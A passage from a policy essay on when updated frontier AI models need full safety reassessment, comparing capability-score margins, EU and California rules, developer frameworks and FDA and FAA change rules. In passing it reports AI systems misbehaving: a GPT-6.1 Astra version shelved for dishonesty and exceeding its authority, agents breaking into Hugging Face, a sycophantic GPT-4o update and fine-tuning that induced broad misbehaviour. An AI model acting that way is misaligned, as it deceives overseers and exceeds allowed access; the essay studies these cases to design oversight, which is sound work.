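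The table lists each OpenAI model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro that scored higher than every earlier OpenAI model. Epoch AI published the scores in mid-2026.

| Model | Released | Score | Rise from the row above | Rise from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | | |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.75 | 3.27 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.72 | 0.97 | 4.72 |
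| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.85 | 1.13 | 5.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.22 | 0.37 | 6.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.91 | 1.69 | 7.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.63 | 0.72 | 8.63 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.29 | 2.66 | 11.29 |

Every step is below 3.5 points, so the rule would have cleared all eight new models, allowing a total rise of 11.3 points in less than nine months. For comparison, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024.

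The result depends on which models can serve as references. OpenAI also released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and it scored 149.84, slightly less than GPT-5. If the regulator had required GPT-5.2 to be compared with GPT-5.1, the release just before it, GPT-5.2 would have failed with a rise of 3.91 points. A developer free to choose would have named GPT-5 Pro instead. The chain also switches between ordinary and Pro models. If each Pro model had to be compared with the previous Pro model, GPT-5.2 Pro would have failed with a rise of 4.24 points.

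A regulator could also require proof that the true rise is below 3.5 points, not just an estimate below it. GPT-5.2's rise of 3.27 points would then almost certainly fail, because Epoch's scores are uncertain by a few points. But the developer could respond by releasing intermediate versions.

### Anchoring the comparison

The simplest remedy is to compare every new version with the last fully assessed one. For drugs, the migraine article similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. The reference version needs solid evidence of its own. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that showing two new therapies are equally good means little if neither has much evidence behind it.

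With a fixed anchor and the same 3.5-point limit, GPT-5 Pro would have passed. GPT-5.2, at 3.75 points above GPT-5, would have needed a full reassessment and, if assessors found its risks acceptable, would have become the new anchor. GPT-5.4 Pro would have been the next to exceed the limit. The other six models would have been cleared by comparison. OpenAI's models would have ended up just as capable. But the two full reassessments would have kept OpenAI from releasing a model more than 3.5 points above one that assessors had examined.

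This seems a reasonable balance between work and safety, although the scores can change between editions of the index. In a later edition, Epoch AI revised the scores of several of these models by up to about 0.6 points. Under the revised scores, the same rule still requires two full reassessments, but now of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5. A regulator would have to specify one edition for each comparison to keep such revisions from changing the status of an unchanged model.

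Anchors also wear out when tests *saturate*, which happens when models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI describes the relation between general capability and the score on a benchmark with an S-shaped curve,

$s = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-a(c-d)}}$,

where $s$ is the expected score, $c$ is the model's capability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On such a curve, the improvement that takes a model from 50% to 75% takes another from 97% only to 99%. With a margin of 2 points, the regulator would notice the first improvement and clear the second.

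A saturated test of a dangerous skill is worse than no test, because a rule against higher scores would clear nearly every successor. A test that both versions nearly always fail has the same flaw. Tests can saturate quickly. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 99.9% in one of the benchmark's two harnesses, so a successor could gain at most 0.1 percentage points there.

When a test is saturated, a regulator can replace it with a harder one and run the anchor model on that too, if the developer has kept the anchor's weights. It can also link several tests into one scale, as Epoch does, so that models can still be compared after any single benchmark stops being useful. But a combined scale can hide a large gain in one dangerous skill.

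### Budgets, ceilings and expiry dates

A regulator could instead limit the total change since the last full assessment. But if it added up all the measured increases, it would count noise as change. Suppose nothing changes from one release to the next, but each measured difference has a standard error of 1 point. The sum of the increases would still grow by about 0.4 points per release on average, exceeding a 3.5-point limit after nine releases. The regulator can avoid this by comparing the latest version directly with the last fully assessed version.

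Budgets make more sense for the risk of wrong decisions. If a developer proposes 20 unsafe versions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 64% of the time. BAC limits this risk by allowing a lower error rate for each test. Lowering the rate from 5% to about 1.3% takes roughly 50% more trials to keep the same power, which is practical for automated benchmarks but harder for trials with human volunteers. Feng and colleagues also warn that their policies can't control errors forever without greatly slowing the approval of good updates.

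An absolute ceiling stops drift beyond a fixed level. A regulator might require a full reassessment of any version that exceeds a certain level of hacking ability, however small the step that got it there. The cost $\delta$ in Feng's second study has a similar role, since the limit on risk doesn't depend on any earlier version. But for most risks of frontier AI, nobody knows where the ceiling should be. A ceiling alone would also allow large increases below it without review.

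Uncertainty in a model's score matters most when the score is near the ceiling. Epoch put Claude Fable 5 at 161.0 in the earlier edition of its index and 162.5 in the later one. With a ceiling of 162, the model would have been cleared on the earlier score and stopped on the later one.

The regulator could also make each full assessment expire. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts might examine a medical program thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between. Two years would be far too long for frontier models. Epoch's frontier score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it would rise about 28 points between assessments, and the leading model would use up a 3.5-point allowance in three months.

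An expiry date of three months would erase most of the time saved by comparing versions, and it would force new assessments of models that had hardly changed. A limit on distance from the anchor is a more efficient way to handle models that change quickly. Expiry dates are still useful for models that change slowly, because people can find new uses for an old model, or new ways around its safeguards, while its scores stay the same.

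## Which changes should trigger a full reassessment

A limit on how far a model may differ from the version last fully assessed is useful only if someone notices when the model changes. Nobody can repeat every test each time a developer edits a prompt, so a regulator needs *change triggers*, rules specifying which changes require a new full assessment.

A trigger can depend on the resources the developer spent on a change, the new version's measured capabilities, the type of change, the time since the last assessment, or new information such as an incident. An ideal trigger would be easy to apply, hard to evade and unlikely to miss a dangerous change. None of the five types meets all three criteria, and most rules now in force combine several of them.

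### One third of the original computation

The most precise trigger in European law applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a company becomes the "provider" of a new model, with legal duties of its own, only if it causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". As an indicative test, the Commission compares the computation used for the modification with the computation used to train the original:

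$C_{mod} > \tfrac{1}{3} C_{orig}$.

For many language models, training takes about $6PD$ operations, where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A modification normally keeps the same number of weights, so $P$ cancels out and the company meets the test if it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did ($D_{mod} > \tfrac{1}{3} D_{orig}$).

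If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misbehave would total about 6 million tokens if each were 1,000 tokens long, which is less than 1/800,000 of the threshold.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. This is deliberate, because it wants small companies to build on existing models without taking on a large developer's duties. But it also justifies the threshold by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. That suggests the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards through cheap further training if it publishes the weights.

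A company that keeps good records can easily count the computation it uses, though not very precisely. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. If both figures in a ratio are that uncertain, a reported ratio of 0.30 could be anything from 0.16 to 0.56.

A company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, must use a third of a fixed legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of $10^{25}$ operations. If the developer used $5 \times 10^{26}$, the fallback is 50 times stricter than the ordinary test, so the company has a good reason to find out the real figure.

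The counting rules also leave room for evasion. A company must count the computation it uses to generate private training data, including data it throws away. But if it trains its model to imitate a stronger one, it need not count the computation used to train the stronger model, so it could add a lot of ability while staying well below the one-third threshold.

Pacchiardi and colleagues treat computation and the amount of training data as proxies for a change in a model's behavior, and recommend experiments to test how well they predict it. They doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance that a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model by less than some limit. Without evidence from such experiments, choosing a threshold of a third rather than a tenth is mostly a decision about how many companies to regulate.

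### A developer's own later versions

The one-third test doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything the developer does after starting the large pretraining run, before or after release, as part of the life of one model. The law firm Orrick concludes in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the developer's later work is "never a new model".

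On this reading, any GPT-6 releases built on the same pretrained model are one model, however much OpenAI changes their behavior. A version based on a new pretraining run is a new model, even if its version number rises by only 0.1. The developer still has to keep assessing a model's risks for as long as the model exists. The European code of practice covers when the developer must repeat the full assessment.

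Samwald and colleagues require a signatory to update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". They give these examples:

- One of the conditions the developer listed in its own report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through more post-training, extra tools or a larger inference budget.
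- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments, such as better testing methods, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

Each such update requires a full assessment, although the developer may reuse the parts of the previous assessment that still hold. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish.

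These grounds cover far more changes than a measure of computation can, and may extend to new harnesses and prompt edits. The list of examples doesn't mention safeguards directly, but a developer that removes a safeguard its case relied on has plainly undermined that case. The weak point is the word "materially", because the developer decides whether a change is material and may be trying to meet a launch date.

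Samwald and colleagues partly make up for this by requiring lighter tests between full assessments. The developer chooses when to run them, and may tie them to time, training computation, stages of development, user access, inference computation or affordances. This makes sense because a developer can frequently run automated tests that take only an afternoon, and the results can show whether the model needs a full assessment.

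The AI Act has a separate test, "substantial modification", for "high-risk" AI systems such as those used in hiring. The term means an unplanned change after release that affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this test doesn't carry over to general-purpose models, because they have no intended purpose in that sense. The two sets of rules can still both apply when a customer builds a product on a general-purpose model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system designed for a harmless use can become high-risk when somebody uses it in another field.

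### "Substantially modified" in California

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's main law on frontier AI, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law defines "frontier model", "deploy" and "model weight", but it doesn't define "substantially modified" or set a numeric threshold for it.

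Instead, a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a report. The developer therefore sets its own trigger, but the law obliges it to follow the framework and forbids materially misleading statements about it. If the developer later loosens the trigger, it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

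Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report with basic facts, such as the intended uses, for a substantially modified version. But they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn how they interpret "substantially modified".

The trigger also does not lead to a full reassessment. A large developer has to summarize whatever assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer whose framework relied on a comparison with an earlier version could apparently satisfy the law by summarizing that comparison.

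From 2027, a state department will review three of the law's definitions every year, but "substantially modified" isn't among them, so its meaning will depend largely on what developers write in their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the thinking behind the law, which is that companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. The report counts the level of detail in the frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

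A detailed definition of a substantial modification is worth insisting on because it lets officials check whether a developer has kept its word. For example, a developer could promise a new report whenever a score on certain hacking tests rises by 3 points, or whenever it loosens a biology filter. Officials would have nothing to check if the developer promised only to use its judgment.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey groups all three states together because they rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a fair argument against writing a number into a statute, but it doesn't rule out asking each developer to publish one.

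### How developers' own triggers changed

Developers themselves once set numerical triggers for retesting. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, included a twofold increase among its triggers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

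Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a developer doubles the computation and its methods become 2.5 times as efficient, effective compute rises fivefold. That increase would have required OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google DeepMind, to test the model. With this measure, a developer can plan tests before a training run starts and pause the run to carry them out. But outsiders can't easily check the efficiency figure, and the measure leaves out anything that happens outside training.

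In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy to require a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" on automated tests in risky areas, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Anthropic said the previous three-month schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods.

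OpenAI's April 2025 revision relied more on judgment. It covered every frontier model the company planned to release, incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability, and significant changes in how an existing model was deployed, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. Google DeepMind made a similar change in September 2025, when it added a further risk assessment for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance.

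The old numbers were becoming a worse guide as developers got more out of post-training, tools and longer reasoning, so this change is not simply developers loosening their own rules. OpenAI's 2025 wording also covers changes in deployment that a count of computation would miss. However, a "meaningful" new capability is harder for an outsider to verify than a factor of four.

Unlike a trigger based on the amount of computation, a trigger based on capability still requires the developer to test a version to find out whether the trigger applies. It also misses changes in behavior. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over dishonesty and a tendency to exceed its authority, and a developer that looked only for new abilities could have cleared it without a full reassessment.

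### Asking what kind of change it is

The FDA's rules for changes to devices already on sale are a useful model for triggers based on the type of change. A maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. FDA guidance from 2017 turns this standard into a series of questions about software changes.

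A maker generally doesn't need a new 510(k) if it changes the software only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to bring the device back to the specification the FDA cleared. For other changes, the maker probably has to file if the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device didn't already control, adds or alters a safety control against such harm, or could significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job. Otherwise, the maker records its reasoning and goes ahead without filing.

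The question about safety controls would work well for AI. A developer that removes a filter on biology requests knows it has altered a safety control, and nobody needs to measure how far the weights moved. The exemptions are sensible too. If OpenAI had needed a full reassessment before withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, the worse version would have stayed in use longer. But this exemption should be narrow, because restoring a version that assessors have already examined is much safer than adding new safety training, which may have side effects.

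Asking whether a change "could significantly affect" safety would work less well than asking a specific question, such as whether the update used a new reward signal. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, so it might honestly have answered no to the broad question, even though the update did use a new reward signal.

An AI regulator should list the specific kinds of change that trigger a full reassessment. The list could include a new pretraining run, a new reward signal, training that makes a model more persistent, a weaker safeguard, new tools that act on the outside world, a much wider group of customers, and publication of the weights. Developers would know in advance which changes count, and an auditor with access to the training records could check whether they had reported those changes. But the regulator would need to add to the list regularly, since developers may invent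 training methods that aren't on it.

### The changed-product rule and the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers also sell new versions of old designs. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's changed-product rule, a maker that changes an approved aircraft must in principle show that the changed parts, and the parts they affect, meet current safety standards, but it can usually rely on older standards if the change isn't "significant". A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.

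The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a 1967 certificate. The aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials didn't know about this expansion. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

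An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the certification in 2019. It found that the FAA had followed the changed-product rule. It also found that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems interact, or how pilots respond. The panel recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

MCAS is a good example of a change that went beyond what its original assessment covered before the product was on sale. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because the failures at Boeing and the FAA went well beyond one rule. But something similar could happen if a developer assesses a model that can only suggest commands and then lets it run them. A trigger tied to the assessment's assumptions would catch this change, if the assessors had written those assumptions down.

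### Elapsed time and new information

A deadline is the easiest trigger to apply and the hardest to evade, because anyone can check whether the date has passed. But it doesn't respond to changes in the model. OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within about a week, so a review every six months would have missed it.

As a backstop, the European code requires a developer to update its report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. No update is needed if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. A separate exemption covers similarly safe models. The frontier has recently been rising by about 7 points every six months on Epoch AI's capability index, so other triggers should nearly always come first for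 flagship models.

The deadline would be most useful for older models that hardly change, but it tends to leave them out because they are no longer among the developer's most capable. For them, the code relies on new information.

New information can reveal dangers unrelated to any change in the model. The code's reference to incidents involving "a similar model" could apply broadly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers with similar agents arguably had grounds to reconsider their own assessments. Better testing methods are also a reason to reassess. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a puzzle benchmark by changing two settings. An assessor who had tested Sol for dangerous skills under the old settings would then have had good reason to test it again.

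California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law doesn't expressly require developers to reassess the model afterwards. Adding that requirement seems like an easy improvement.

A reassessment triggered by new information may come after somebody has already been harmed. A developer can also avoid one by not looking for problems. This trigger therefore works only if developers must also monitor their models after release and report what they find.

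### Five updates under each rule

Five hypothetical updates show how differently these rules work:

- **Prompt edit:** two new lines tell the model to be blunter.
- **Narrow fine-tune:** the developer trains the model on 6,000 examples of legal drafting.
- **Long reinforcement-learning run:** the extra training uses 40% as much computation as the original training, with no gain in efficiency.
- **New harness:** the model gets a long memory and can run programs for days.
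- **Removed safeguard:** the developer switches off a filter on biology requests for all customers.

The table shows whether each update would probably trigger the rule. In the first row, an outside company makes the update. The last two rows apply the rules for devices and aircraft by analogy, and many of the other entries depend on judgment too.

| Rule | Prompt edit | Narrow fine-tune | Long reinforcement-learning run | New harness | Removed safeguard |
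|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third test | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| EU code, report update | If behavior changes materially | If behavior changes materially | Very likely | Likely | Yes, if the risk case relied on it |
| California SB 53 | Developer decides, probably no | Developer decides, probably no | Developer decides, probably yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Early effective-compute triggers (2, 4 or 6 times) | No | No | No | No | No |
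| Early three-month triggers | No | At the next check | At the next check | At the next check | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Probably no | Only after an unexpected gain | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| FDA software questions | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed-product rule | Probably no | Probably no | Possibly | Yes, if it breaks an assumption | Yes, if it breaks an assumption |

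The early effective-compute triggers would have missed all five updates, since even the long training run raises total computation only to 1.4 times the original. The EU's one-third test catches that run but misses the removal of the safeguard, which takes almost no computation and could be the most dangerous of the five.

No rule reliably triggers a full reassessment for prompt edits or narrow fine-tunes. Most of these updates don't need one, but regulators shouldn't ignore them, because Grok's antisemitic posts followed changes to a few lines of its instructions. The best approach is probably to run a quick automated comparison on every update and require a full reassessment only if the comparison finds a problem or the update is on the list of risky changes.

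Combining triggers reduces the number of missed changes but increases the number of false alarms. Suppose a developer makes 100 updates a year, of which 5 are dangerous. One trigger catches 70% of the dangerous updates and another catches 60%, and each also goes off for 10% of harmless ones. If they work independently, using both leaves only

$0.3 \times 0.4 = 12\%$

of the dangerous updates undetected, compared with 30% for the better trigger alone. But the number of alarms rises from about 13 to about 22 a year, and about 18 of those are false. (All of these numbers are made up.) If each alarm leads to a month of work by outside evaluators, the second trigger is expensive. If it leads to a day of automated tests, it is a bargain. Triggers are also less independent in practice than in this example, because two tests that don't look for sycophancy will both miss it.

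### Splitting a large change into small ones

A developer can try to avoid a full reassessment by releasing a large change in pieces. Sometimes this happens unintentionally, because frequent small releases are normal in software development.

The EU's one-third test is vulnerable to this. Suppose several companies modify a model in turn, each using slightly less than a third of all the computation spent on it so far. If each company treats the model it received as the original, total computation grows by a factor of nearly 4/3 each time. After five modifications it has grown by a factor of

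$(4/3)^5 \approx 4.2$,

and none of the companies has become a provider. A single company could attempt the same thing in stages. The Commission promises a case-by-case assessment, so it could add the stages together, but its guidelines don't explain how it would treat them.

Whether a new version triggers a full reassessment depends largely on which earlier version it is compared with. The FDA tells makers to compare a changed device with the version in their most recent clearance, and to consider the cumulative effect of all the changes since then. The FAA considers a change to an aircraft together with earlier relevant design changes, although the 737 MAX shows that such a rule isn't enough. California's law doesn't specify which "existing frontier model" a developer should use as the baseline, so a developer could compare each weekly update with the previous week's and never find a substantial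 modification.

The European code, at least as written, is harder to evade through a series of small updates. The developer has to check whether its case for the model's safety still holds, whatever the size of the latest update. If ten small updates have together undermined that case, the tenth requires a full assessment even if it was the smallest. The code also requires a log of changes for each updated report, but the log can omit model updates that never trigger a report.

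A regulator could close that gap by requiring the developer to log every change since the last full assessment, including prompt edits and changes to safeguards. The regulator would apply its triggers to the whole log as well as to the latest entry, just as a cumulative budget limits the total change in a model's scores. Because changes can interact, the developer would also have to test the current version against the last fully assessed one.

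## Approving a plan of changes in advance

A regulator can also review updates before the developer has made them. The FDA does this for medical devices through the *predetermined change control plan*, which a maker submits along with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the maker can later make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

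Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, an intensive-care program that sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the retrained program passes the tests in the plan, the maker updates the label, tells users and releases the new version without the FDA reviewing it first.

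### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It replaced a December 2024 edition that describes a plan's contents in detail. Judging by Brown and Szewczyk's summary of the newer edition in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the plan's three parts are the same in both.

The *description of modifications* lists each change and the reason for it. The maker also has to say how often it expects to make updates, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same one. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. In Apple's plan for a feature that detects irregular heart rhythms, a list of software changes defined "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms, according to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third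 Party Review?*

The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. The maker must also check features it isn't trying to change. The FDA expects the tests to compare each modified version with both the original and the last modified version. This approach is close to the approval policies that did best in the simulations by Feng and colleagues.

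In the *impact assessment*, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. If OpenAI had needed to write one for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it might have thought harder about how the changes would act together.

### Limits and departures

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and usually within its narrower indications. Brown and Szewczyk give the example of a program that examines skin lesions. Its maker could plan to support other smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but could not plan to add heat imaging or to offer the program directly to patients.

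A 2024 draft guidance for devices of all kinds appears to exclude more. The FDA Group's list of its exclusions includes fixes for safety problems or recalls, new patient populations, and most changes that may need new clinical data. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* points out that the law gives the FDA "wide latitude" over what a plan may include, so most of these limits are the agency's own policy.

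For a change outside the plan, the maker goes back to the FDA's ordinary questions about software changes. If the change is in the plan but the maker can't follow the protocol, the maker will probably need a new submission. A version that misses a pass mark stays off the market, and the maker records the failure. The maker may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is fair when a test computer breaks down, but a determined maker could use it as an excuse to keep retesting.

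A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. A maker that wants to change the plan usually has to file again.

### Which version later devices must match

Section 515C keeps planned changes from making predicate creep worse. Anyone who uses a device with a plan as a predicate must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared, before any planned changes. Without this rule, a maker could change its device step by step under a plan, and a rival could then claim equivalence to the latest version, which the FDA had never reviewed.

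The effect is easiest to see with numerical margins, although the FDA doesn't use them. Suppose a new device may differ from its predicate by at most $\epsilon$, and a plan may move a device by at most $P$ from its cleared version. After $k$ further clearances, the device on sale can differ from the first by at most

$k\epsilon + P$.

Without the anchoring rule, each new device could start from the modified version of the last, and the limit would be $k(\epsilon + P) + P$. If $\epsilon$ and $P$ are both 3 points and there are five further clearances ($k = 5$), the limit is 18 points with the rule and 33 points without it.

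The rule keeps planned changes from adding up across clearances, but it doesn't affect the ordinary chain of clearances. Once the FDA clears a later submission that includes the planned changes, that version can serve as a predicate. Brown and Szewczyk advise makers to time their submissions with this in mind. The FDA doesn't intend to review again whether earlier planned changes were adequate, although it wants a summary of them and of how the device now performs. If reviewers accept those changes without examining them, the limit is looser in practice than the formula suggests.

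An AI regulator could close the gap by requiring a full reassessment before a version modified under a plan becomes a reference model. The developer could still sell the modified version in the meantime.

### How often makers update AI devices

Makers of AI devices have seldom asked the FDA to clear a retrained model. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced 416 AI devices through 567 FDA authorizations up to July 2023. Makers had updated 101 of them at least once, but reported retraining on new data for only six, or 1.4% of the 416.

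The researchers name all six products, so the count is easy to check, and it is probably a little low. Their table of examples includes a larger training set for another clearance of BriefCase, one of the six. They may have treated both clearances as the same device. Another 22 devices had changes to the model that the makers didn't explain. If all of those involved retraining, the total would be 28, still under 7%.

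FDA records also omit updates too small to need a submission and any that makers carried out under a plan. The study therefore shows how rarely makers sought clearance for retraining, but they may have retrained models more often.

The median gap between successive authorizations was 17 months, several times as long as the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The most common update, in 55 devices, added a new task, such as finding fractures in ankles as well as wrists. A plan usually can't cover a new task. Wu and colleagues think companies earn more by marketing new features than by improving old ones, and they note that a maker with a plan still has to pay for the testing.

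This may help explain why most makers of AI devices don't use plans, as Eglovitch reported in May 2026 in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who did the research, called the low use a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

Retraining can also worsen a model's performance elsewhere, even when it achieves its purpose. Wu and colleagues trained models to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays from one hospital, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 X-rays from another. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Fine-tuning a model trained at a Boston hospital on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) raised its AUC on NIH X-rays from 0.782 to 0.850, but lowered its AUC on the Boston X-rays from 0.878 to 0.610. The update would have passed a protocol that tested only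 for the intended improvement.

### The FDA's paper on generative AI

A plan of changes suits a device with one job and a few measures of success. Generative AI's uses and measures of success are harder to specify. On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't propose any policy, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it would inform future guidance.

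The FDA is considering evaluating devices in a way that resembles how doctors qualify. A device would first take standardized tests of its safety, clinical skill and reliability, and of its handling of multi-step tasks if it acts on its own. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device alongside normal care while hiding its answers from the clinicians. Riskier devices would need more evidence, and only some would need a study that follows new patients. The tests would cover the finished device as patients or doctors use it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that testing the underlying model alone would not be enough.

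The first round of tests would also be the baseline for later versions. After a change, the maker would repeat those tests, possibly under a predetermined plan. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for handling changes that range from a note in the maker's own records to FDA authorization beforehand.

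If the baseline means the original pass marks rather than the original scores, a modified device can perform worse than the original and still pass. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes retesting against pass marks set in advance. Suppose the pass mark for recognizing emergencies is 90% and the device first scored 97%. A modified device could score 91% and pass, although it misses three times as many emergencies. To catch this, the maker would have to compare the two versions directly, as the guidance on plans already recommends.

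### Updates by the model's supplier

Many makers of generative AI medical devices will build on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Google. When the supplier updates that model, the device can change without the maker doing anything. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the supplier's model can affect what the device refuses to answer and how it formats its output. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers should handle such updates.

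One idea is a voluntary "master file", in which the supplier would give the FDA confidential information about its model, including its training data and known failures in health care, and commit to announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission, but they would still have to prove that their own devices work. The FDA recognizes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make such a file useful.

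Until suppliers make commitments of that kind, a device maker can try to negotiate a contract that keeps it on a fixed version. It can also rerun a set of tests every night to notice unannounced changes, as Innolitics suggested to the FDA in 2024. Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring of AI services suggests that such changes are a realistic worry.

### Early responses

The proposal that has drawn the most interest, which the FDA is considering, is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favors this trade. It argues that a study before release measures one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because it sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, but its argument is reasonable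 for fairly common errors that doctors can correct.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. She writes that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the monitoring may require new legal powers. She also objects that a maker has to derive its pass marks from a specification of what the device should do, and the FDA's paper doesn't explain how to write one for a product whose answers vary and may keep changing. Both responses are early reactions from advisers to the industry, published before the comment period closed on 19 October.

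Lenz's objection applies more strongly to frontier models, which have no single medical task to specify. The trade is also riskier for them, because some possible harms are too severe to discover only after release.

### Which frontier updates could go in a plan

The maker of the intensive-care alarm can state both what it will do and what the result should be. A frontier developer can do the same for some updates. It knows what will happen if it restores an earlier version, and it can predict fairly well what a stricter filter or a compressed copy of the model will do.

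Fine-tuning is harder to approve in advance. The developer can list the subjects and the number of examples, but Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples of insecure code to make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, and almost any limit on quantity would allow that many. A plan could allow fine-tuning on harmless subjects only if the tests also covered behavior unrelated to those subjects.

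Before a long run of reinforcement learning, the developer knows what it wants to improve but little about how else the model will change. OpenAI could have planned for a version of GPT-6 Astra that abandoned fewer tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have met that goal despite being more deceptive. New pretraining runs are even less predictable, and better harnesses can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. Approving a plan for changes like these would mean approving whatever the developer produced.

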